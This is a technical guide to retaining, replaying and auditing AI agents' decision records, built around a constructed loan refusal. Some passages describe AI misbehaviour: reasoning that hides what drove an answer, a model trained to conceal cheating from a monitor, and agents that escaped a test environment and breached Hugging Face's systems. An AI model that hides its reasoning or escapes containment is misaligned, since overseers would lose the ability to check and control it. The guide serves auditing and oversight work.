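According to Darinor's guide, a hash proves what ran, and a snapshot explains it. If storage is limited, Darinor recommends hashing everything and keeping full copies of whatever is hardest to reconstruct, especially retrieved data and the agent's memories. A lender that uses Sharif's format has to keep these copies outside the log.

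When a record is deleted in response to an erasure request, the format replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's identifier, time and place in the chain, and gives the reason for the deletion. The tombstone also stores the original record's hash, so that software can accept the changed entry without reporting tampering.

A tombstone for the constructed refusal would show that a decision record once existed, but not that the agent had rejected the application. It would also omit the policy's identifier, although that identifier reveals nothing about the applicant. Every tombstone has the outcome "success", even if the original action was blocked, so anyone counting outcomes in the log should exclude tombstones.

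Tombstones also make it easier for an employee to hide an embarrassing record. The employee could replace it with a tombstone citing the GDPR, and the chain would still pass its checks. The standard tombstone has no field for who requested or approved the deletion. The lender should keep a separate, sealed record of every deletion that includes those details, and compare it with the tombstones.

The August version adds an optional "content fingerprint", a hash of the full content that can remain in the tombstone after erasure. Sharif presents it as proof that the content existed. But the hash uses no secret key, and the EDPB generally considers unkeyed hashes inadequate protection on a public blockchain. The lender could instead use a keyed hash and destroy the key when it erases the data.

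### Copies that other companies hold

The model provider's copy of a request can serve as a second record, but only briefly. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps business customers' requests for 30 days by default and keeps nothing under some customers' terms. If the constructed lender's provider used the same 30-day default, its copy of the requests from 6 March 2026 would be gone by early April, more than 17 months before the dispute. The lender would have to retrieve whatever it needed before the provider deleted that copy.

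Changing suppliers is another common way to lose records. If the lender replaces the company that hosts its logs, it may receive the entries without the schema, the data dictionary or the material needed to check the signatures. Its contract should require a complete export, including these items, before the service ends. The lender should also try opening a few old records using only the exported files while the supplier is still obliged to help.

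The lender faces the same risk when it closes one of its own systems. Staff may archive the database but discard the program that managed the encryption keys, which would make every encrypted record permanently unreadable. The lender should name a department to take responsibility for the archive once the project team has gone, and give that department the keys, the old schemas and the schedule for renewing time-stamps.

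### Litigation holds

A litigation hold suspends normal deletion of material that may be evidence in a lawsuit. The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI shows how broad a hold can be. News publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, partly at users' request. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

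On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. A few days later, the court denied OpenAI's request to reconsider, according to an overview by the law firm Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

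The parties later agreed to narrow the hold. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court, Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the general duty to preserve new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, wherever the requests came from. The federal rule on lost electronic evidence still applied.

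The dispute then moved to what OpenAI had to hand over. In January 2026, a judge ruled that it must produce 20 million anonymised logs (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). In March, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

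In July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI replaced conversation identifiers with hashes and made billions of redactions, hiding the names of news outlets and reporters. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

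The case concerns chat logs, not decisions about individuals, but it has lessons for a lender. The lender must be able to stop deleting selected records without stopping all deletion. It can apply a court's exemption for data from certain countries only if its records show which country each case came from. The allegations about redactions, whether or not they are true, also show that preserved logs can still lead to disputes if nobody can search them for material relevant to the case.

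When the applicant in the constructed example complains in September 2027, the lender should suspend deletion of the decision record, version 3 of C-12, the definitions and schemas needed to read them, and the applicant's encryption key. Otherwise, a program that deletes old keys on schedule could make the evidence unreadable even if every file survives. The lender should also write to the income supplier the same day to ask it to keep its log, because the lender's hold doesn't stop the supplier from deleting it. The lender should record who ordered the hold, what it covers and when it ends, so normal deletion can resume.

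### A retention plan by type of record

This plan is for the constructed lender. National law may require longer periods, and a litigation hold overrides every date in the table.

| Type of record | Keep until | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's data in the decision record | The period for legal claims has passed | Delete the data and its encryption key |
| Rest of the decision record: rule, system, steps and authority | The lender no longer needs it for audits | Delete it, or keep it if nobody can link it to a person |
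| List of pseudonyms | The lender deletes the applicant's data | Delete the applicant's entry |
| Rules, definitions, instructions and tool definitions | No surviving record refers to them | Delete them after an automatic check |
| Schemas, data dictionaries and conversion records | No record in that format survives, including originals | Delete them |
| Time-stamps, certificates and public keys | The last record they protect is gone | Renew until then, then delete |
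| Technical logs with no role in a decision | Any legal minimum has passed and engineers no longer need them | Delete them automatically |
| Full text copied by a gateway | The daily comparison is finished | Keep only hashes and any text involved in a mismatch |
| Records of deletions and holds | Nobody can still challenge the deletion or hold | Delete them; they should contain no more than a case number |

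The lender should delete decision records before the schemas and shared rules they depend on. If it deletes a schema or rule first, the records become unreadable but still contain the applicant's data. The lender would then remain legally responsible for that data without being able to use it to explain the refusal.

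## Replaying a past decision and asking for its reasons

If the constructed lender's record is still readable in September 2027, an investigator may want to rerun the decision or ask the agent why it declined the loan. Either can produce useful evidence, but people can easily mistake a rerun under new conditions, or an explanation written afterward, for an account of what happened on 6 March 2026.

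### Four kinds of replay

The word "replay" covers at least four operations, and each answers a different question.

| Operation | What runs | Question it answers | For the constructed loan in September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record walkthrough | Nothing new, or the harness with stored model answers | What did the agent receive, send and decide? | Possible if the record survives |
| Rule recalculation | Fixed rules on the recorded inputs | Does the outcome follow from the rule and these figures? | 1,040 / 2,450 = 42.4%, above version 3's 40% cap: declined |
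| Same-model rerun | The original model on the recorded inputs | How often does this agent reach this outcome? | Impossible, because the provider has retired the model |
| Present-day rerun | A newer model, a newer policy or current data | What would happen now? | Possible, and the result could go either way |

In a record walkthrough, the investigator reads the requests, tool replies and answers in order. Software can also rerun the harness with the stored answers. The rerun can reveal a fault in the harness, such as code that records "declined" when the model's answer referred the case to an employee. It can't test the model, because it reuses the model's stored answers.

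Rule recalculation gives the same result every time, so it is the best test wherever it applies. It can check the ratio in C-12 but not a requirement that needs judgement, such as "stable" income.

A rerun with the same model must hold everything else fixed, including the tools. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes a rerun that calls the live tools again from one that supplies frozen replies, recorded in the original run. With live tools, a different outcome may come from changed data rather than the agent. Frozen replies avoid that problem, but they may not cover every call. If the agent requested three months of income data in the original run but requests twelve in the rerun, the record contains no matching reply. The lender should stop that rerun and count it as incomplete, since the three-month figure doesn't answer the new request. It should also disconnect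 the rerun from the live loan system, or the applicant might receive a second refusal.

Rerunning the decision today can't show why it came out as it did in March 2026. If the rerun approves the loan, the cause might be the new model, the new version of C-12 or a pay rise. If it declines, the reasons may differ from the original ones. The lender can still use the rerun to find old refusals worth reviewing, or to decide whether to offer a loan today.

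### Why the same model can answer differently

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same input can produce different outputs. When the temperature setting is 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory runs on the same input should be identical.

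In practice, a model given the same prompt at temperature 0 often gives different answers. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

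The cause lies in how computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the first sum.
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A model's calculations involve huge numbers of such additions. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny but can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. An applicant's result could therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other people were using the provider's servers at that moment.

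Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix slowed the model down; in a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, adopted the same approach. A lender can use this approach if it runs its own model, but it can't turn it on in a commercial provider's servers.

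Later results differ on how much temperature 0 helps without that fix. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that it greatly reduced variation, leaving some only on items where two options were almost equally likely for the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that it did not reduce variation between repeated evaluations of agents, and sometimes increased it. These findings are compatible because *M-GATE* tests single answers, while an agent takes many steps, and one near-tie early in a run can change every later request.

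Many customers can no longer choose temperature 0. Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, don't accept it. Google deprecated the temperature setting for its Gemini models in July 2026, and Anthropic's current interface rejects it. For these models, the lender can only repeat the run many times and count the outcomes.

The recorded settings can also be wrong. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs showed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the software had never sent that setting, so the provider's default applied. Anyone who reran those cases using the logged value would have tested a different configuration.

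### How much agents vary between runs

Three studies from 2026 measured how much agents vary when given the same inputs. They used older or small models, so their percentages don't apply to a lender's agent, but the studies show what to compare in a replay.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, gave clinical agents 50 tasks that could involve ordering a test, a drug or a referral, and ran each task five times. With an 8-billion-parameter model at temperature 0.7, the agent placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 it placed an order in some runs and none in others, and in 28 it recorded a different code, value or dose. At temperature 0.05, the orders differed in 11 of 21 tasks with orders, but never in code, value or dose.

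The benchmark's pass-or-fail score hid much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed, although the agent did materially different things from run to run.

Khatchadourian compared 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial cases. In one set of cases about faulty data, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every run for 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order in every run for only 26%. In one case, about a record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but one also called the tool for escalating the case to a person. A lender that compared only the final word "declined" would miss a difference like that. In three cases, another model used the same tools in the same order across runs but reached different decisions.

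The recorded decision may not have come from the model. When Khatchadourian's software couldn't find a valid decision in an answer, it entered a default, which was "quarantine" for the data cases. These defaults looked the same as real answers in the logs. If the constructed lender's harness entered "declined" whenever it couldn't read the model's answer, a rerun might reproduce the refusal only because it repeated the same software fault.

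Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. The models called tools in a fairly consistent order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The arguments they sent to those tools were less consistent, averaging 0.69 overall and 0.52 for deliberately vague requests. This suggests that a vague rule such as "income must be stable" will produce more variation than a fixed ratio.

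In Yagubyan's study, differences in arguments did not predict failure, because many were harmless, such as "Alice" versus "alice" in a search that ignores capitalization. In the clinical study, the differences included doses. The lender therefore has to decide before the test which differences matter. For a loan, requesting a different period of income would matter, but changing the order of two independent lookups probably wouldn't.

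### Reporting repeated runs

In a variant of the constructed loan example, version 3 of C-12 also requires stable income, and the applicant is a long-established freelancer. Before the provider retires the model, the lender reruns the case 20 times with the recorded instructions and tool replies. The agent declines the loan in 17 runs and approves it in three.

The lender shouldn't report only that the agent declines 85% of the time, because 20 runs can't measure the rate that precisely. It should add a range. Bellibatlu and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard method that works for small samples. For a share *p* of *n* runs, the 95% range is:

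(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For 17 refusals in 20 runs, this gives (0.946 ± 0.184) / 1.192, or about 64% to 95%. The simpler textbook formula would give 69% to just over 100%, which is impossible.

| Refusals | Runs | 95% range for the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 20 | 64% to 95% |
| 20 | 20 | 84% to 100% |
| 170 | 200 | 79% to 89% |

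Even 20 refusals in 20 runs would be consistent with an agent that approves the case about one time in six. A short test with no exceptions is therefore not enough for the lender to describe an agent as deterministic.

The number of runs also affects any claim that an agent "always" gives the same answer. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that chooses one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. All of its answers will match in 73% of tests with three runs, but in only 43% of tests with eight. A supplier could therefore make the same agent look more consistent by using fewer runs per test.

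Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid this by also reporting the share of pairs of runs that differ. The constructed test has 190 possible pairs, of which 17 × 3 = 51 combine a refusal with an approval, so 27% differ. More runs would make this estimate more precise without steadily raising it.

A full report of the constructed test would include:

- the date, the model's reported name and the settings
- which inputs were frozen and which were live
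- the number of runs started, completed and stopped, with the reason for each stop
- the number of each outcome, with its range
- any differences in the steps, such as a referral to an employee

The result shows how the agent tends to decide this case, but not why the original run refused. All 20 runs had the same inputs, so the inputs can't explain why 17 reached one decision and three reached the other. The difference came from sampling or from rounding on the provider's servers, and the record of the original run doesn't include either.

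An applicant who would have received a loan in perhaps one run out of seven has good grounds to ask for a human decision. The lender could also run its agent on cases repeatedly in advance to find the kinds it decides inconsistently, and send those to an employee.

### When the original model is gone

A decision can be rerun on the same model only while the provider still serves that model, and the provider may redirect the old name to a different model. On 9 March 2026, three days after the decision in the constructed example, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 8 October it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and those for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

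Google announced these changes in its release notes, but a program that used an old name would still receive answers. An investigator could believe they were rerunning the original model when they were testing its successor. Anthropic's interface returns an error for a retired model, which is inconvenient but harder to misread. Before counting any run, the lender should compare the model name in the response with the one in the decision record.

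The table shows what had happened by early December 2026 to some models that a lender could have been using on 6 March.

| Model | Status | End of service |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Shut down; the name leads to a newer model | 9 March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Retired | 5 August 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Scheduled for shutdown | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Scheduled for retirement | 22 January 2027 |
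| Claude Opus 4.6 | Active | Not before 5 February 2027 |
| Gemini 2.5 models | Available only to customers who have actively used them | No date announced |

No provider has promised to serve any of these models in September 2027. Even if a model is still in service, an auditor may not be able to use it. The restriction on Gemini 2.5, for example, may exclude an outside auditor with a new account.

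On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 in 60 days. A notice period like that is the lender's last chance to rerun open disputes and a sample of borderline cases, and the lender should keep the results with the original records. If a complaint arrives after the model is retired, as in the constructed example, the lender can no longer rerun the decision on that model.

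### Kept weights and access

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models put into significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic said it can't keep every model in service because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. OpenAI's page on retirements contains no comparable promise about weights.

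Anthropic has made one exception to the loss of access, for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant those requests liberally, but does not commit to keeping every future model available in the same way.

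Preserved weights are useful to an auditor only if the provider agrees to run them. The auditor would also need the software that served the model, any instructions the provider added, and similar hardware. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a calculation that gives the same result every time on one machine may give a different result on another chip or software version. Restored weights could show how the old model tends to answer but might not reproduce a particular answer word for word.

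A lender that must be able to rerun decisions years later can also use a model with publicly available weights, keep its own copy along with the serving software, and run both in a mode that gives repeatable answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that choosing the most probable token every time gave exactly reproducible results on their own server. The lender would have to accept slower processing and possibly a weaker model. Most lenders would do better with a complete record and a rule that a clerk can recalculate.

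### What NovaFabric can replay

NovaFabric is an open-source recorder that saves each agent run as a folder of files, called a Run Capsule, and can seal it with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in an append-only log. The project's October report, *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), labels every feature as working, experimental, planned or a future design. The project as a whole describes itself as beta software.

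The report describes five replay modes, and some of their names suggest more than the modes do.

| Mode | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Lets a reader inspect the record without running anything | Works today |
| Semantic | Scores the similarity of the recorded answers' wording, not their meaning | Works today |
| Exact | Reports whether a run has the fixed environment and seeds that an exact rerun would need | Works today |
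| Mocked | Runs the agent's program again with stored answers from the model and tools | Works today |
| Intervention | Changes a recorded answer and runs the program again to see what follows | Experimental |

None of these modes reruns the original model, and "exact" runs nothing at all. Mocked replay is a record walkthrough done by software, and its results repeat because it uses the model's stored answers.

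By default, mocked replay stops with an error if the program makes a call that has no recorded answer or leaves a recorded answer unused. This is useful because either event means the program has departed from the original run. A permissive setting lets the replay continue, but some model calls may then go to the live provider, and an investigator could end up with a mixture of answers from 2026 and 2027. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so the lender should run replays on an isolated machine.

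In September 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili published an evaluation of an earlier version, which was still far from routine use. No replay contacted a live model in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten tool-using workloads ran to completion, because the software couldn't yet supply stored tool replies. The October version supplies them for MCP tools, and experimentally for some others, but nobody has repeated the evaluation. Support for several popular agent frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, is still planned, as is a mode that would stop an agent whose record can't be sealed.

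The settings used during recording also determine what a later user can replay. For many tools outside MCP, NovaFabric keeps only hashes of the replies unless the operator chose one of its two fullest recording levels. A mocked replay can't include calls that have only a hash.

The file format isn't final either. The project plans to freeze version 1.0 only after independent partners approve it, and already has a program that converts older capsules. A lender that adopts NovaFabric now should keep the original capsules and a copy of the software that wrote them.

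### What "auditable" means by replay

Another open-source library, auditable, uses "replay" to mean checking a past decision against current conditions. In an example from its documentation, an agent pays a supplier $4,200 when the budget is $10,000. The budget later falls to $3,000. The library applies a rule to the recorded payment and the current budget, finds that the payment no longer fits, and reverses it.

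A developer supplies the rule for this replay as a short function, and no model is used. The rule may differ from the one that applied originally. The payment in the example was within budget when the agent made it, so the reversal doesn't show that the agent made a mistake.

Suppose the example applicant's income has risen to 2,700 euros by September 2027. The same repayments of 1,040 euros would then be 38.5% of income, and a check against version 3's cap would no longer support the refusal, although it was correct in March 2026.

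The library is better suited to catching decisions that go out of date within minutes or days, such as a payment approved against an old budget. USC's *auditable*, a page by the project's developer, warns that the ledger supplied with the library is only for demonstrations and tests, so a company has to build its own way to reverse real payments. Many actions, including some loan refusals, cannot be fully reversed.

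### Whether stated reasons reflect what drove the answer

Reruns show only how often an agent reaches an outcome, so an investigator will turn to the reasons the agent gave. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but experiments show that this text can leave out something that changed the answer.

Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have found a plausible argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it.

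Those percentages describe two models from early 2025, and Anthropic retired one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2026. The figures are not a reliable guide to models in use today. The method is still useful because it compares a stated reason with a measured influence instead of judging whether the reason sounds convincing.

In 2026 tests by Yao and colleagues, the recorded outcomes of similar past cases had a large effect on refund and claim decisions. An explanation that cited only the written criteria would therefore have left out a major factor.

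Agents' accounts of their own actions can also be wrong, sometimes through no fault in the model. In the clinical study, the benchmark returned a success message for the agent's orders without sending them anywhere. When Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the destinations, they found the real record server would have rejected some of those orders. An agent that then reported "order placed" would have been repeating the success message it received.

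Seyedkazemi Ardebili distinguishes what an agent reports about its reasoning from its observable actions, and limits NovaFabric's claims to those actions.

### Testing a stated reason

An investigator can accept some parts of a stated reason and reject others. In the constructed record, the agent's reason was that "repayments of 1,040 euros are 42.4% of income". The investigator can apply three checks to this reason.

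**Is it supported by the record?** The figures come from the application, the credit register and the income tool, and the arithmetic is correct. Khatchadourian proposes measuring the share of an output's checkable claims that evidence from the same run supports. This measurement requires the relevant values with their units and dates, because finding the same numbers in a document doesn't prove that one exceeded the other.

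**Is it sufficient under the rule?** Version 3 of C-12 requires a refusal above 40%, so this reason alone justifies the outcome. "The applicant's finances look weak" would not be enough to justify a refusal, even if it were true.

While the model is still available, the lender can test the agent's stated reason by repeatedly rerunning the case with an income of 3,000 euros. This lowers the ratio to 34.7%, so the reason no longer applies. If the agent then approves nearly every time, the ratio probably matters as much as the agent said. If the agent keeps declining, something else is influencing the decision.

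A reason can pass the first two checks and still not be what led to the answer. That may not matter to the applicant if the rule required the refusal anyway, but it matters a great deal if the rule left room for judgement, because the applicant's name or address might have influenced the answer instead. The lender would have to vary those details in the same way to find out.

### Summaries of reasoning

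Many customers never see the full reasoning. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all returning summaries instead for many of their reasoning models. Summarizing is another step at which information can be lost. If the full reasoning contained "the figure may be before tax, but I will assume it is after tax", a short summary could easily reduce it to "checked the applicant's income".

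The record should show whether it contains the full reasoning, a provider's summary or no reasoning. It should not have a field called "reasoning" that holds whichever text was available. If a provider returns the full text only in encrypted form, the lender should mark the reasoning as withheld, because the lender can't read it and may never be able to.

### Explanations requested later

In September 2027, someone at the lender might paste the decision record into a chat window and ask why the agent declined the loan. The current model didn't make that decision, so it would produce a new explanation from the record alone. The original model would have to do the same, because it would retain no memory of the run.

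The same is true of an explanation requested a minute after the decision. The model can read its earlier answer if the harness includes the conversation, but it writes the explanation as new text, and another request might produce a different one. In Yagubyan's study, identical requests produced exactly the same final response less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had used the same tools in the same order.

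Such an explanation can still help a reader find their way through a long record. The lender should store it separately and label it clearly, as in this constructed entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Explanation requested after the decision |
| Date and requester | 14 September 2027, complaints team |
| Written by | "example-model-3", which did not make the decision |
| Material supplied | Decision record 2026-03-06-0417 and C-12 version 3 |
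| Question | Full text attached |
| Use | Guide to the record; not evidence of what the agent did on 6 March 2026 |

The lender should base its reply to the applicant on the rule, the figures and the recorded steps. EU law entitles the applicant to an explanation of the procedure the lender actually applied, and a later model could give a plausible but wrong account of that procedure without anyone at the lender noticing.

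### Why reasoning text is still worth keeping

A reason that may be incomplete can still contain evidence that exists nowhere else. Suppose the agent's reasoning on 6 March 2026 had included the words "income of 2,450 euros a year". The figures, the rule and the outcome would be the same, but the investigator would know the agent had probably misread the unit. They could then search for the same phrase in other refusals from that month.

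*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a similar benefit. A second model was much better at catching an agent cheating on programming tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions. The paper also reports that training a model to avoid incriminating thoughts could teach it to hide them while it continued to cheat.

An admission or a visible mistake in the reasoning is therefore a good lead, but reasoning that looks sound doesn't clear the agent. Investigators should check any lead against the tool replies and, if the model is still in service, rerun the case with the suspect detail changed.

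The lender also has to save the model's reasoning on the day of the decision. It can't recreate the reasoning later, because a rerun produces different text and a retired model can't be run at all. The text may repeat sensitive details about the applicant or speculate about them, so the lender should treat it as personal data, with the same access limits and deletion date as the application.

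## Auditing a past decision

When the applicant in the constructed loan example complains in September 2027, an auditor has to reach a finding from the surviving records. The complaint may be too vague for any record to confirm or refute, such as "your system treated me unfairly", so the auditor first has to restate it as a claim that records could settle.

### From a complaint to a finding

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes a form for such statements. A claim about an agent is auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

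- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which links the possible evidence to a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of them. An auditor who sees the figures before settling the claim could choose, perhaps unintentionally, the version of C-12 that makes the refusal look right.

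Accountants already work this way when they check an organisation's statements. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 Revised*, an international standard for checking statements other than past financial accounts, lets an auditor accept the work only if the criteria are suitable and the auditor expects to get the necessary evidence. The auditor can't agree to change the terms later without a reasonable justification, and even then can't ignore evidence gathered before the change.

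For an agent's decision, the procedure has six steps:

1. Rewrite the complaint as one or more auditable claims, and agree on the decision rule with the operator.
2. Get each record from its writer where possible. Ask the operator to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant.
3. Check the seals, and compare the harness's record with the other accounts in both directions.
4. Reconstruct the decision: the rule, the information, the authority and the action.
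5. Apply the decision rule, including to evidence that points the other way.
6. Report the verdict, any missing record and anything that no record could show.

Software can help with the fourth step. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them. The paper demonstrates the system on data analysis and coding. The system can link only what it observed.

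### Three verdicts

Suppose the claim is that every action in some group complied with a policy. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in the group broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records cover every action in the group, and each action complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither. The auditor names the record that is missing.

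An auditor can conclude that a required step, such as an approval, was skipped only if the log that should record it is complete for the period in question.

The paper extends *Auditable Agents*, published in April 2026, which deals with one action at a time. It proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the action complied, however many other events the log contains. C-12 depends on repayments, income and a cap, so even a detailed log of the constructed loan would not show whether the refusal complied if it omitted the cap.

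ISAE 3000 has a similar outcome. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

### The email case

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies these verdicts to a hypothetical case. A firm's agent reads one client's folder, summarises it and emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That version requires a permission from the authorization server, naming the recipient and the attachment's hash, which a signed-in person must approve before the email goes out. One approval can cover several documents for the same recipient.

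The auditable claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it excludes emails without attachments and allows approval in batches. A client who relied on the original statement might have expected it to cover those emails and to require individual approval.

An auditor should be able to settle the claim from three records: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of permissions, and the log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The case covers five states of evidence.

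| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets it email any address | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the approval came first | This email complied |
| C | For another email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no permission | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
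| D | For a third email, the agent's log names no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state A, the configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it did in March. In state C, the finding is only that the email lacked the permission that P-7 requires, and the user may well have wanted to send it.

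In state D, reporting a violation would be wrong, because the lost log may have contained a valid permission. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a record-keeping fault. In state E, people share the agent's account, so one of them may have sent the fourth email. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each message, the auditor would know whether one of them did.

### Why one exception is enough

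One email was enough to contradict the claim in state C, but supporting it would have required evidence about every email sent that month. The paper explains this difference by comparing two possible histories.

An auditor wants to check whether an agent had permission for every email it sent in March. The log shows two emails, both with valid permissions, but the agent may also have sent a third without permission and left it out. The log would be identical in either case, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable", even if the log is signed.

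The auditor can tell the two histories apart by the gateway's log, which has two entries in one and three in the other. Once the auditor has established that the agent sent the third email, and that a complete permission log contains no permission for it, the claim is false in every history that fits the records. Finding more compliant emails or losing the other records wouldn't change that.

The same argument applies to approvals. If only the agent's software records them, the log could look the same even if nobody had approved anything.

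An operator that wants auditors to be able to support its claims needs a record that no action can bypass. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes routing every external action through a control point that records the action before carrying it out. This captures every external action only if the agent has no other way to reach the outside world, so the auditor still has to look for one.

The paper's proofs assume that the operator may omit actions from its log but never invents them, and that the other writers are accurate. The assumption about the operator is optimistic, because researchers in the Hearsay study made a harness add false entries. An auditor should therefore confirm an apparent violation with a second record before contradicting a claim.

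The team did not test the method empirically and ran no agent in the email case. It proposes a test in which researchers would plant known violations in complete records, then delete fields or whole records, or shorten a log and sign it again. They would count correct verdicts and false findings of violation, and measure how long each check took. Ojewale and colleagues also call for studies of how auditors and regulators use audit trails in practice. The proofs show which conclusions a set of records can't justify, but nobody has yet shown that auditors who use the method make fewer mistakes.

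### What access the auditor needs

To check the refusal in the constructed loan against C-12, the auditor doesn't need the model. They need:

- the decision record, with the shared texts, schema and data dictionary it refers to
- the dated policy store, including waivers
- the keys and time-stamps for checking seals
- the records of conversions, deletions and litigation holds
- the loan system's history and the income supplier's log, or the saved result of the lender's daily comparison

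The auditor can start by asking for an Auditability Card, a short disclosure proposed in *Auditable Agents*. It states which actions and stages the system records, which policies software can check, how far the record traces responsibility, what protects it from changes, and what happens if logs are missing.

The kind of access an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how an audit's accuracy depends on access to the model's internals, the number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the internals for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, but access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another.

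Those two experiments used small classifiers that the team trained for the purpose, so the numbers don't apply to a lender's agent. The experiments do suggest that a lender that refuses to open up its system could offer more data instead for some audits, but not all.

In practice, outside investigators may get very little access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

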